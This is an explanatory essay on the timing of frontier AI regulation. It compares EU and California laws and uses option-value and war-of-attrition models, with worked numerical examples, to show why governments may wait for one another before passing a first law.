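# When to regulate frontier AI: the waiting game among governments

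## What does a government decide when it decides when to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments make for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies in a few places build these models, but people use them almost everywhere. Every jurisdiction can therefore write its own rules now or wait to see how another jurisdiction's rules turn out. A jurisdiction here is any body that can make binding rules for its territory, whether a country, the European Union, or a state within a federation. Governments that wait can avoid the mistakes of the first to act, but if they all wait, there are no mistakes to learn from.

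The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of this problem that a single government faces as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some of that evidence will come with time. The rest, which covers what compliance costs, whether firms obey, and whether the reports they file are useful to regulators, emerges only after a jurisdiction adopts a rule. Some government has to go first to produce this evidence, which others can then use without adopting a rule themselves.

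### What the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code or analysing images. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which helps explain why so few developers do it. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, but people disagree about the precise definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. Some definitions only compare a model with the best existing ones, while others also consider how dangerous it is. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), for example, limited the term to models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

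A law needs a threshold that developers can check, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bases its threshold on computing power. The act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois uses the same two numbers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

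The rules come in five main kinds. A disclosure rule makes a developer publish how it assesses and handles risks, or report serious incidents to the government. A testing rule requires checks for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. An audit rule requires an audit by outsiders, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. A liability rule makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand.

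Each kind of regulation has a known weakness. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that disclosure can expose trade secrets, that nobody has settled what a test should count as "safe enough", and that liability works poorly when harm comes from a use the developer never foresaw. Legislatures have so far tried the lighter kinds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding American state bills failed while bills close to existing industry practice became law. This limits what a government can learn by waiting, because years of experience with disclosure will reveal little about how licensing would work.

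Any of these laws is hard to undo. When the European Union wanted to postpone parts of its AI Act, it needed a second law, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). By the time a rule is changed, firms have also hired staff and rebuilt their processes around it, and other jurisdictions may have copied it. A government that waits can learn more before making a choice that is hard to reverse, a benefit economists call the option value of waiting. But some harms are just as hard to reverse, and Curl and Rozenshtein think preventive rules are most valuable in those cases.

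### Four dates

A law has at least four dates, though news reports tend to give only one. Proposal is the day a government or legislator puts a draft forward, enactment is the day the draft becomes law, and application is the day its duties begin to bind firms. Enforcement begins when an authority can investigate and punish a breach. The European rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 show how far apart these dates can be.

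| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 (the AI Act as a whole) | 7 January 2025 |
| Enactment | June 2024 | 29 September 2025 |
| Application | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The EU was first to propose, enact and apply its rules. Its duties for model developers began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), and its text does not postpone the state attorney general's power to seek penalties.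 California could therefore punish a breach seven months before the EU could, even though its bill appeared about seven months after the EU had enacted its law.

An earlier law is not necessarily a stronger one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the EU's ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A law may also take effect long after it is enacted. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025, but its amended version takes effect only in January 2027. Colorado enacted a law on AI discrimination in 2024 and then postponed its start.

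The later dates matter more to a government that hopes to learn by watching others. When a law is enacted, that government can see which wording a legislature could agree on. Once the law applies, it can begin to see what compliance costs, but only enforcement shows how the authority and the firms behave when they disagree. California's emergency services office is due to publish its first summary of reported incidents in January 2027. Illinois had enacted a law closely modelled on California's by July 2026, before it could read that summary.

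### Four quantities

According to CSIS, governments weigh the protection of citizens against innovation and competition with other countries. For a question about timing, it helps to divide the decision into four quantities instead.

One consideration is the harm that a rule would have prevented while a jurisdiction went without it. This may be much less than all the harm AI does there, and it is hard to see. SB 53, for example, addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A government could go for years without a rule against such an incident, suffer no harm, and wrongly conclude that waiting had carried no risk.

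A government that can learn from other governments' rules has a reason to wait. A learning spillover is information that one jurisdiction's rule produces and others can use without adopting the rule themselves. Its value depends on transferability, the chance that one jurisdiction's experience shows whether the rule would work in another. A lesson from a place with a similar economy and courts is therefore worth more than one from a very different place. Evidence from American states is partly consistent with this. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state policies and found that nearness best predicted how they spread between 1950 and 2000. Policy diffusion, in which one jurisdiction's choice affects the choices of others, could produce that pattern through learning. But neighbouring states also compete for the same firms and share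 many of the same problems, so the pattern alone cannot show that they learned from one another.

The cost of acting alone, or first-mover cost, is what a jurisdiction loses by regulating before others. It includes the mistakes that followers avoid and investment flight, which happens when firms, capital or products leave for places without the rule. This cost is probably small for a rule requiring developers to publish a document they already write, and much larger for a licence that could delay a release by months.

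However, a government can gain by setting the template that others adopt. It gets rules abroad that suit its own firms, and a larger say in what the industry treats as normal. The best-known case is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale among American states. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how New York revised its frontier AI law to bring it closer to California's. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's text has clearly spread to other states, but it is harder to say how much California gained from that.

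Acting now instead of waiting a year prevents a year of harm and may let a government set the template for other countries' rules. Waiting may bring lessons and avoid the disadvantages of going first. A government should act now if the benefits of acting outweigh those of waiting. All of these benefits except preventing harm depend on what other governments do during that year. If none of them acts, the government that waited has learned nothing from abroad and still faces the disadvantages of going first. If one does act, the government that waited gains the lessons but may have lost the chance to set the template. Governments therefore have to guess what each other will do when they make this comparison.

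### Waiting games and preemption races

Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another in this way, and a simple example introduces most of its vocabulary. Ana and Ben share a lane that is blocked by snow. Each is a player, someone whose choice affects the result. A clear lane is worth 10 to each of them, and the effort of shovelling is a loss of 4 to whoever does it. A player's payoff is what they end up with after gains and losses are added up. If Ana shovels alone, she gets 6 and Ben gets 10. If both shovel, each still loses the full 4 and gets 6. If neither does, both get 0.

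An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Ana shovelling while Ben stays indoors is an equilibrium, because Ana's payoff would drop from 6 to 0 if she stopped, and Ben's would drop from 10 to 6 if he joined in. It is asymmetric because the two behave differently. Ben shovelling while Ana stays indoors is another asymmetric equilibrium. Both are efficient, and each neighbour prefers the one in which the other shovels.

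In a symmetric equilibrium both neighbours follow the same plan. Here it must be a mixed strategy, in which each player leaves the choice to chance with fixed probabilities, because if both always shovelled or neither ever did, either could do better by switching. Suppose each shovels with probability *p*. Shovelling brings a certain 6. Staying indoors brings 10 if the other shovels and nothing otherwise, which averages 10*p*. A player will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, so *p* is 0.6. Nobody clears the lane on 16 percent of mornings, and both shovel on 36 percent, when one would have been enough. If the work costs 8 instead of 4, *p* falls to 0.2 and the lane stays blocked on 64 percent of mornings, although clearing it would still be worthwhile for either neighbour alone.

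In a model of governments, the probability can stand for outsiders' uncertainty about a country's politics rather than random choice by ministers. Outsiders cannot know, for example, whether a coalition will hold or whether a bill will survive its committee.

Time adds two things to the decision. The first is discounting, which means counting a later payoff for less than the same payoff today. Someone who values 100 pounds in a year the same as 95 pounds now has a discount factor of 0.95, and values 100 pounds in two years at about 90. Discounting gives a government a reason not to delay, because a rule's benefits count for less the later they arrive. It also reduces the value of lessons that will arrive late and the weight given to harms far in the future.

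The second is that a player who does nothing today can choose again tomorrow. If the snow stays on the ground, Ana and Ben are in a waiting game: each prefers that the other move first, and both lose something every day that neither moves. Economists call this a war of attrition. The opposite is a preemption race, in which players move early because leading is better than following. Hotel guests who put towels on the best sunbeds before breakfast are in one. If one guest comes down at eight, another comes at half past seven, and they keep coming earlier until the sunbed is barely worth the lost sleep. Governments racing to set the legal template could likewise pass a law before anyone has worked out what it should contain.

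Whether players race to move first or wait for each other depends on whether the leader or the follower does better, and that can change. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2018) models two firms that share an unprofitable market and can each pay to switch to a new one. Profits in both markets vary at random. When the new market is attractive enough, each firm rushes to switch first. When it is worth entering but less valuable than having the old market to oneself, each firm hopes the other will leave, and switches only with some probability in any short period. When the new market is so poor that the firms lose nothing by waiting, neither moves.

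The model is about firms, and governments care about more than profit, but two of its features also apply to governments. First, the same governments could shift from a waiting game to a preemption race from one year to the next, for instance after an accident raises the demand for rules or when a large economy looks ready to write them. Second, two governments that both do nothing are not necessarily waiting for each other, because each may think a law is not yet worth having.

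### Two possible outcomes

Systematic delay occurs when jurisdictions wait for one another and the first law therefore comes later than would be best for them as a group. It resembles the mornings when Ana and Ben both stay indoors. A late law alone does not establish systematic delay, because the lateness may have another cause, or an earlier law may not have been better for the group.

In staggered experimentation, some jurisdictions act early and others later copy, amend or reject what they did. This is closer to the equilibrium in which one neighbour reliably shovels, except that the other also watches how it goes. A sequence of dates is not enough to establish this either, since a government that copies a law before anyone knows how it works has followed without learning. The two outcomes can also overlap, because the first law might come too late and every government that follows could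 still learn a good deal from it.

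## When should a government wait even if it has no one to copy?

A government with no foreign laws to study can still have a good reason to wait, because it does not know how dangerous frontier AI is and may know more next year. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the government could still undo later and on whether it would learn more without a rule in place.

### A rule that might turn out useless

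In this example, a licensing rule costs 40 to introduce, in whatever units the government uses to compare gains and losses. The 40 covers a new agency, rebuilt processes at the firms and delayed products. Repealing the rule would recover none of it. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the rule prevents harm worth 20 this year and 100 over all later years. If not, the rule prevents nothing. Next year the government will learn whether the danger is real, with or without the rule. The example ignores discounting, which would complicate the sums without changing the point.

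Acting now is worth half of 120, minus 40, or 20 on average, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a government that waits introduces the rule only if the danger proves real. Half the time it gains 100 minus 40, and half the time it gains nothing, so waiting is worth 30 on average. The option value of waiting is the difference, 10. On average, the government saves 20 by not introducing a useless rule and loses 10 through harm it could have prevented in the meantime.

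Economists reached this result by studying companies. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, gives the general rule that a firm that cannot undo an investment and is unsure of the payoff should demand more than a positive expected return before it commits. The case for waiting depends on how hard the decision is to undo. If repeal recovered half of the 40, acting now would also be worth 30, and the government would gain nothing by waiting.

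### Harm that nobody can undo

Harm can be as permanent as the cost of a law. Suppose some dangerous use of AI becomes established during a year without the rule, and a rule introduced next year then prevents only 60 of the later 100. Waiting is then worth half of 20 (60 minus 40), or 10, while acting now is still worth 20. With these numbers, the government should act at once if a year's delay would make more than 20 of the 100 impossible to prevent.

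Climate policy involves the same two kinds of permanence, and *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models the problem more fully. In the model, a government can cut emissions once, at a cost it can never recover, and does not know whether the damage from each unit of pollution is trending up or down. It revises its belief as it observes the damage. Its best plan is to act once its confidence in a rising trend passes a threshold, which rises as time passes and evidence builds up. The government waits longer on average when the damage fluctuates more from day to day, but acts earlier on average when the possible trends are steeper. Whether more uncertainty justifies more delay therefore depends on what the government is uncertain about.

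*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a stronger claim for acting early: in complex systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards only adds up. If AI harms grow that way, a short delay could do far more damage than a premature rule. But a government deciding early would have little data to check whether they do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

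David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, he wrote, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

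Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become hard because so many other technologies depended on the car, a problem he called entrenchment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI, where firms keep deploying systems in critical infrastructure and may recognise the harm only after it has happened.

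To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. When the cost of a remedy is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs. His advice applies to laws as well as machines, so it counts against creating a large licensing agency as much as against building an untested model into every hospital.

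Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could judge how much it was worth spending to monitor the air for it. Even choosing flexibility sensibly requires some ability to predict. Croy thought that people usually have some, and that the dilemma is too stark because it assumes they have almost none.

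The record since 1980 supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of four decades of experience, found that the tension between knowledge and control is real but not absolute. A new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and regulators can then work out what to control. They limited car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and still brought the pollution under control. The review counts such cases as successes only where natural systems could absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing. Its list of the risks that have been hardest to manage includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes a general-purpose AI model.

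### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, working paper 2023, published in a journal 2024) models how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is the kind that leads to a disaster, meaning that its uses turn out to do damage across many sectors. If a disaster comes, it comes at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

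Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the risk. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster at some point, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year is larger than

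μ × λ × η × *L*

Here μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *L* is a stuck sector's total loss over all later years, discounted to today. The example starts with μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5. Their product is 0.005, so a sector should switch if this year's gain exceeds 0.5 percent of *L*.

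Sectors where the damage would be small pass this test first, and the rest follow as μ falls. Gradual adoption is best because it limits how much of the economy is stuck if the disaster arrives. Adoption also speeds up over time. The loss a sector can tolerate doubles when μ falls from 20 to 10 percent, and it doubles again, from a higher level, when μ falls from 10 to 5 percent.

Surprisingly, full adoption should take longer when a technology improves faster. With a discount rate of 4 percent a year, it should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a sector stuck with it suffers losses that grow faster. The other is that most of the value of a fast-improving technology lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives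 up little of it.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Damage of 1 a year, discounted at 4 percent, adds up to about 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, but to 500 if it grows at 3.8 percent, because the growth almost cancels the discounting. The general result is also limited, since faster improvement can speed up adoption in the early years and the slowdown depends on damage after a disaster exceeding the technology's benefits.

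In this model, the government has to make a rule early if society is to adopt the technology slowly. Firms bear only part of the damage the technology causes, so they switch to it too early if left alone. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxes on use, and a "regulatory sandbox" that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed one assumption and gave nearly the opposite advice. In his two-period model, society learns about harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible uses that society allows, so only full use is certain to reveal it.

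Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 a year, that harmful AI does damage of 30 a year, and that AI has a 36 percent chance of being harmful. The expected damage is 10.8 a year, so a society that could not learn whether AI is harmful would not use it. But one year of full use loses only 0.8 on average and reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 64 percent chance that AI is safe and society gains 10 the next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that expected gain is worth about 5.8 today, so society should start at once and stop if harm appears.

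In general, full use is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and δ the discount factor. With the numbers above, that limit is about 49 percent. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) If society could never withdraw AI once it was in use, the best choice with the same numbers would be a little under half of full use in the first year, which is enough to learn something without committing fully.

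The table shows how each way of learning changes the best level of use in the first year, compared with a society that cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who, before seeing any evidence, expects AI to do more good than harm.

| | Society can stop using AI | Society cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| Learning without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

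The two models differ on whether the speed of learning depends on how widely people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it does not, mostly for simplicity, though they say early use might in practice help learning or increase the risk. Gans calls their version "lab learning". He thinks it works for medicines and building codes, where a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but do damage once millions use it.

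By that standard, frontier AI fits partly in each model. A developer can test before release whether an AI system gives useful help with a weapon, but no laboratory test can show what ten years of AI tutoring does to schoolchildren. Legislators worried mainly about catastrophic misuse therefore have more reason to restrict AI first and learn in the meantime, while those worried about schools or jobs have more reason to allow its use before the effects are known and monitor it closely.

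Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) later combined the two ways of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*, where a firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. They proved that capping how fast the firm may scale up, and adjusting the cap along the way, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain. That research takes computing power away from building stronger models, even when no one is using the technology.

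### The argument for not passing a law

Rinehart (2025) applies the option argument to legislators in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators hold something similar, because they can use their authority now or keep it until they know more. Passing a law today gives up that flexibility, so legislators should count the loss among the law's drawbacks. When a technology is new and moving faster than the law, the best response is therefore often to wait.

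He answers the objection that the risks are too high by pointing to existing law. By his count, the US federal government already has over 500 rules, standards and similar documents that bear on AI, and it can also use consumer protection law, product recalls and past court cases on discrimination. He thinks speculative risks should be handled by the federal government, not by hurried state bills. For existential risks, he holds that "detection is more important than prevention".

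The licensing example partly supports him, since waiting was worth 30 and acting only 20. But that government received its news for free and faced a limited loss while it waited. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the management literature that not every postponed decision is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a later decision that still matters.

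If no news arrives, the government faces the same even odds next year, and a rule introduced then is worth only 10. Waiting beats acting now only if the chance of news is above 50 percent. Some news about AI comes without new laws, from academic research, court cases and accidents that become public. But developers hold much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities, and they may have no duty to share it.

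The condition that harm be bounded is harder to meet. If the example also included a 1 percent chance of an accident this year that would cost 1,000 and that the rule would prevent, the expected loss from waiting would be 10, which cancels the whole option value of waiting. At that probability, any larger accident makes it better to act now, even though waiting would look wise 99 times out of 100. Existing law supports Rinehart's argument to the extent that it already prevents some of the harm. But recalls and lawsuits mostly begin after a product has reached the public, which is too late for an accident on this scale.

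Waiting can also weaken a government's ability to act later. Companies and users who depend on a technology will resist limits on it, which is the political side of Collingridge's entrenchment. A legislature that could easily pass a licensing law today may no longer have the votes in five years, even if it has the evidence by then.

Rinehart's remark about detection suggests a policy between a full rule and none. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 5, prevents no harm itself, and makes developers report enough for the government to know by next year whether the danger is real. The rule is worth half of 60, minus 5, or 25. If no news would arrive without it, that is better than either licensing now, worth 20, or waiting, worth 10. Waiting is better than the disclosure rule only if the chance of news arriving anyway is above 75 percent. The option argument is therefore strong against an expensive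 licence that is hard to undo, but much weaker against a cheap rule meant to produce information.

Disclosure would still not show how a licence works in practice. A government on its own can learn that only by trying one, while a government with neighbours might be able to learn from their licences.

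## How does the chance to copy others delay the first law?

Suppose a rule for frontier AI has a 60 percent chance of working. If it works, the government that adopts it gains 10 after all costs, and if it fails, that government loses 10. The only way to find out is to try the rule. A government with no neighbours should adopt it at once, because the average gain is 2 and waiting would provide no new information. A government with a neighbour in the same position may do better to let the neighbour try first. If both reason this way, a rule that either would have adopted alone can go untried for years.

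### A model of the wait

In general terms, the rule works with probability *p* and brings a gain *B*, or fails and brings a loss *L*. The first government to adopt it can expect

V = pB − (1 − p)L

A year later, everyone can see whether the rule worked, and the other governments copy it only if it did. Their gain comes a year late, so they multiply it by the discount factor *d*, and following is worth *dpB* when the leader acts. With *p* = 0.6, *B* = *L* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, leading is worth 2 and following is worth 5.4. Following is worth more because the follower avoids the risk of failure and loses a tenth of the possible gain to the delay.

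This illustration adapts economists' games about investment. It treats all governments as identical, assumes that a rule that works in one place works everywhere, and leaves out investment flight and the benefits of leading.

Nobody appears to have published a model in which governments choose when to pass an AI law and learn from one another's results. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, presents a similar model in which two governments each choose between a familiar policy and an experimental one, see both results, and choose again. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, governments also learn from one another's experiments. But both models have only two periods, so they cannot show how many years might pass before the first law.

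The models that deal with AI are about other questions. *AI regulation* describes governments that compete through their AI rules. In ProMarket's summary, a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the regulator decides whether to step up its efforts. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) does include players who wait to learn from others, but they are AI firms deciding when to deploy a product. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is also about firms, which may agree to slow their development of AI.

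### How long the governments wait

Let *r* be the chance that at least one other government acts this year. A government that waits has a chance *r* of becoming a follower, which is worth *dpB*. Otherwise nobody acts and it faces the same choice next year. In the symmetric equilibrium, acting is always as good as waiting, so next year's choice is worth *V* then and *dV* today. The government is therefore indifferent when

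V = r × dpB + (1 − r) × dV

Because *pB* − *V* equals (1 − *p*)*L*, this becomes

r = (1 − d)V / [d(1 − p)L]

The numerator is the loss from a year's delay, which is a tenth of 2, or 0.2. The denominator is the expected loss from failure that a government avoids if someone else tests the rule, which is 4, or 3.6 after discounting for a year. Dividing 0.2 by 3.6 gives an *r* of 5.6 percent.

With two governments, each has a 5.6 percent chance of acting each year, and the first law takes about 8 years on average. The table shows what happens when more governments join.

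| Number of governments | Chance that a given one acts each year | Chance that any of them acts each year | Mean delay before the first law | Chance of no law in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 10.8% | 8.3 years | 32% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 13.5 years | 49% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6.2% | 15.3 years | 53% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 5.6% | 17 years | 56% |

Ten governments take longer than two to produce a first law, even though any of the ten could act. Each is willing to act only if the chance that another will is no higher than 5.6 percent. When nine others share that chance, each government hardly ever acts. The mean delay never exceeds 17 years, however, because the total chance that some government acts cannot fall below 5.6 percent.

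The delay depends heavily on how promising the rule looks. With two governments, it averages almost 20 years if the rule has a 55 percent chance of working, but less than 3 years if the chance is 70 percent. Above about 91 percent, both act immediately, because the risk of failure is too small to justify losing a year. Below 50 percent, neither acts. The delay is also longer when governments care more about the future, because they lose less by waiting. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the average delay from 8 years to 18.

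### What the wait costs

In the symmetric equilibrium, two governments have an expected payoff of 2 each, or 4 together. They would also get 4 together if both adopted the rule today without looking at each other. If one adopted it today and the other followed, the leader would get 2 and the follower 5.4, for a total of 7.4. Ten governments together get 20 in the symmetric equilibrium but would get 50.6 with one leader and nine followers.

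Almost all of this waste comes from delay. When the first law arrives, there is a 97 percent chance that only one of the two governments has acted and the other can follow. That sequence is worth 7.4 in the year it begins, but it usually begins so late that its value today is little more than half of that. If both governments waited eight years before one adopted a rule and the other copied it a year later, a historian might call this staggered experimentation and overlook the initial wait.

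Faster feedback does not help these two governments. If a rule's results take two years to appear instead of one, following is worth less, so each government is more willing to lead and the mean delay before the first law falls from 8.3 years to 6.9. Each government's expected payoff is 2 in both cases, because the longer wait cancels the benefit of seeing results sooner.

Economists have found similar effects among firms, which they model with a kind of game called a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced these games in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, according to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988). In such games, a larger reward for the follower usually delays the first move. Xu (2016), in *Strategic Management of Operational Resources Under Uncertainty*, found that this need not hold when the follower learns gradually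 from the leader's sales. Faster learning lets the follower decide sooner, but it can also make further watching more worthwhile. The first investment may come earlier or later, depending on how promising the market looks at the start.

### The same game with a leader

The better sequence, in which one government acts at once and the other follows, is also an equilibrium. If governments A and B both expect A to lead, B waits, because it gets 5.4 by waiting and only 2 by acting. A knows that B will not go first, so it acts today, which gives it 2 rather than the 1.8 it would get by acting next year. Neither could gain by changing only its own choice. If A did not act today, the same reasoning would apply a year later.

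Leading is the worse role, but A still expects a gain of 2, the same as in the symmetric equilibrium. B's expected gain rises from 2 to 5.4. Faster results help here too, because they let B gain sooner without making A hesitate.

The same payoffs can therefore produce systematic delay or staggered experimentation. Strumpf found the same pattern in the two-period model, which has an equilibrium in which both governments decide at random whether to experiment and two in which exactly one experiments. With ten identical governments, there are ten equilibria with a single leader. To predict a long delay, one has to know whether the governments agree about who will go first, as well as whether they want to learn from one another.

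A small change in expectations can settle which government goes first. Suppose B believes that A has a 10 percent chance of acting this year, instead of 5.6 percent. Waiting is now worth 2.16 to B, more than the 2 it would get from acting first, so B stops considering a first move. If A realises this, A should act at once. But if each government thinks the other is the likely leader, both wait. Identical governments have no obvious way to avoid this confusion. Real governments differ in how much they would gain from a rule and lose by going first, which may make one of them the natural leader.

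Agreeing on who goes first cannot help if the first government to try the rule would expect to lose by it. With a 40 percent chance of success, the leader would lose 2 on average, while each follower would gain 3.6. Ten governments would together gain 30.4 if one of them tried the rule, but none has a reason to, so the only equilibrium is that nobody ever acts.

### Learning from the fact that someone acted

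The followers described so far wait to see a law's results, but legislatures often copy a law before it has any. Strumpf recounts that ten American states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Copying a new law is not always this careless. If a government has evidence that its neighbours lack, such as confidential tests of an AI model, they can infer something about that evidence from its decision to act.

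Chamley and Gale (1994) studied this kind of learning in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. In their game, an unknown number of players find an opportunity to invest. Finding one is a good sign about the economy, and the more players have found one, the better the investment is likely to be. But each player knows only about its own opportunity until others reveal theirs by investing. A player's return does not depend on how many others invest, so the only reason to wait is to see what they do.

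In a simple example with two governments, each privately commissions a study of the same rule. Before the studies, the rule is equally likely to work or fail. Each study gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and only a government with a favourable study will consider acting first. The rule brings a gain of 9 if it works and a loss of 11 if it fails. Its average value is therefore 1 given one favourable study, about 2.8 given two, and −1 given one favourable and one unfavourable study.

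With a discount factor of 0.9, a government with a favourable study adopts the rule at once with a probability of 75 percent. If it waits and sees the other government adopt the rule, it learns that both studies were favourable and adopts the rule too. If the other government does not act, that government's study was probably unfavourable, and the first government drops the rule for good. Even when both studies are favourable, there is a 6 percent chance that both governments wait. Each then infers that the other's study was probably unfavourable, and neither ever adopts the rule, although it has a 69 percent chance of working on their combined evidence.

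In this equilibrium, a government with a favourable study expects to gain 1, the same as if it could not see its neighbour. This result is general. According to lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, "Strategic delay dissipates all of the gains from learning from market activity."

Slow legislatures also have less reason to wait for one another than quick ones. Chamley and Gale showed that when players can respond to one another almost instantly, the game ends very quickly and investment can collapse through herding, as players treat others' inaction as a reason to stay out. This collapse does not happen when responding takes longer. In the example, if a government needed four years to observe its neighbour and pass its own law, it would lose more by waiting than it could gain, so every government with a favourable study would act immediately.

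Adding players eventually has no effect on how many invest early or how much information they reveal. In a very large group, each player who could invest does so with a probability close to zero, but the chances that none, one or two of them will invest settle at fixed values. These few investors provide all the information, and every extra player joins those who wait. As in the table above, this happens because if extra players made early investment more common, waiting would become better than acting, and the early investors would wait too.

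In a very large group, the wait ends abruptly. Investment stays low until a noticeable share of the players has acted. The rest can then work out how many others had found an opportunity, and they either all invest or all give up. If the players are also patient, they almost never make a bad investment together, because nobody joins in before the evidence is strong, but they sometimes all abandon a good one. Governments in a game of this kind are therefore more likely to all pass up a useful law than to all copy a useless one.

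A wave of similar laws is consistent with a long wait beforehand. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examines climate laws passed by 199 countries and the EU between 1990 and 2024. Countries tended to pass more of these laws after other countries had passed more in the previous year. Theories of free-riding predict the opposite, because each country has less reason to cut emissions when others are already doing so. Melnick's explanation is that countries also learn from each other, since a new law signals that the country passing it expects a green economy to pay off. Melnick acknowledges that the correlation does not prove this. It also does not rule out that countries were waiting for information, which would produce few laws for a while and then many at once.

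### Trying a policy again and again

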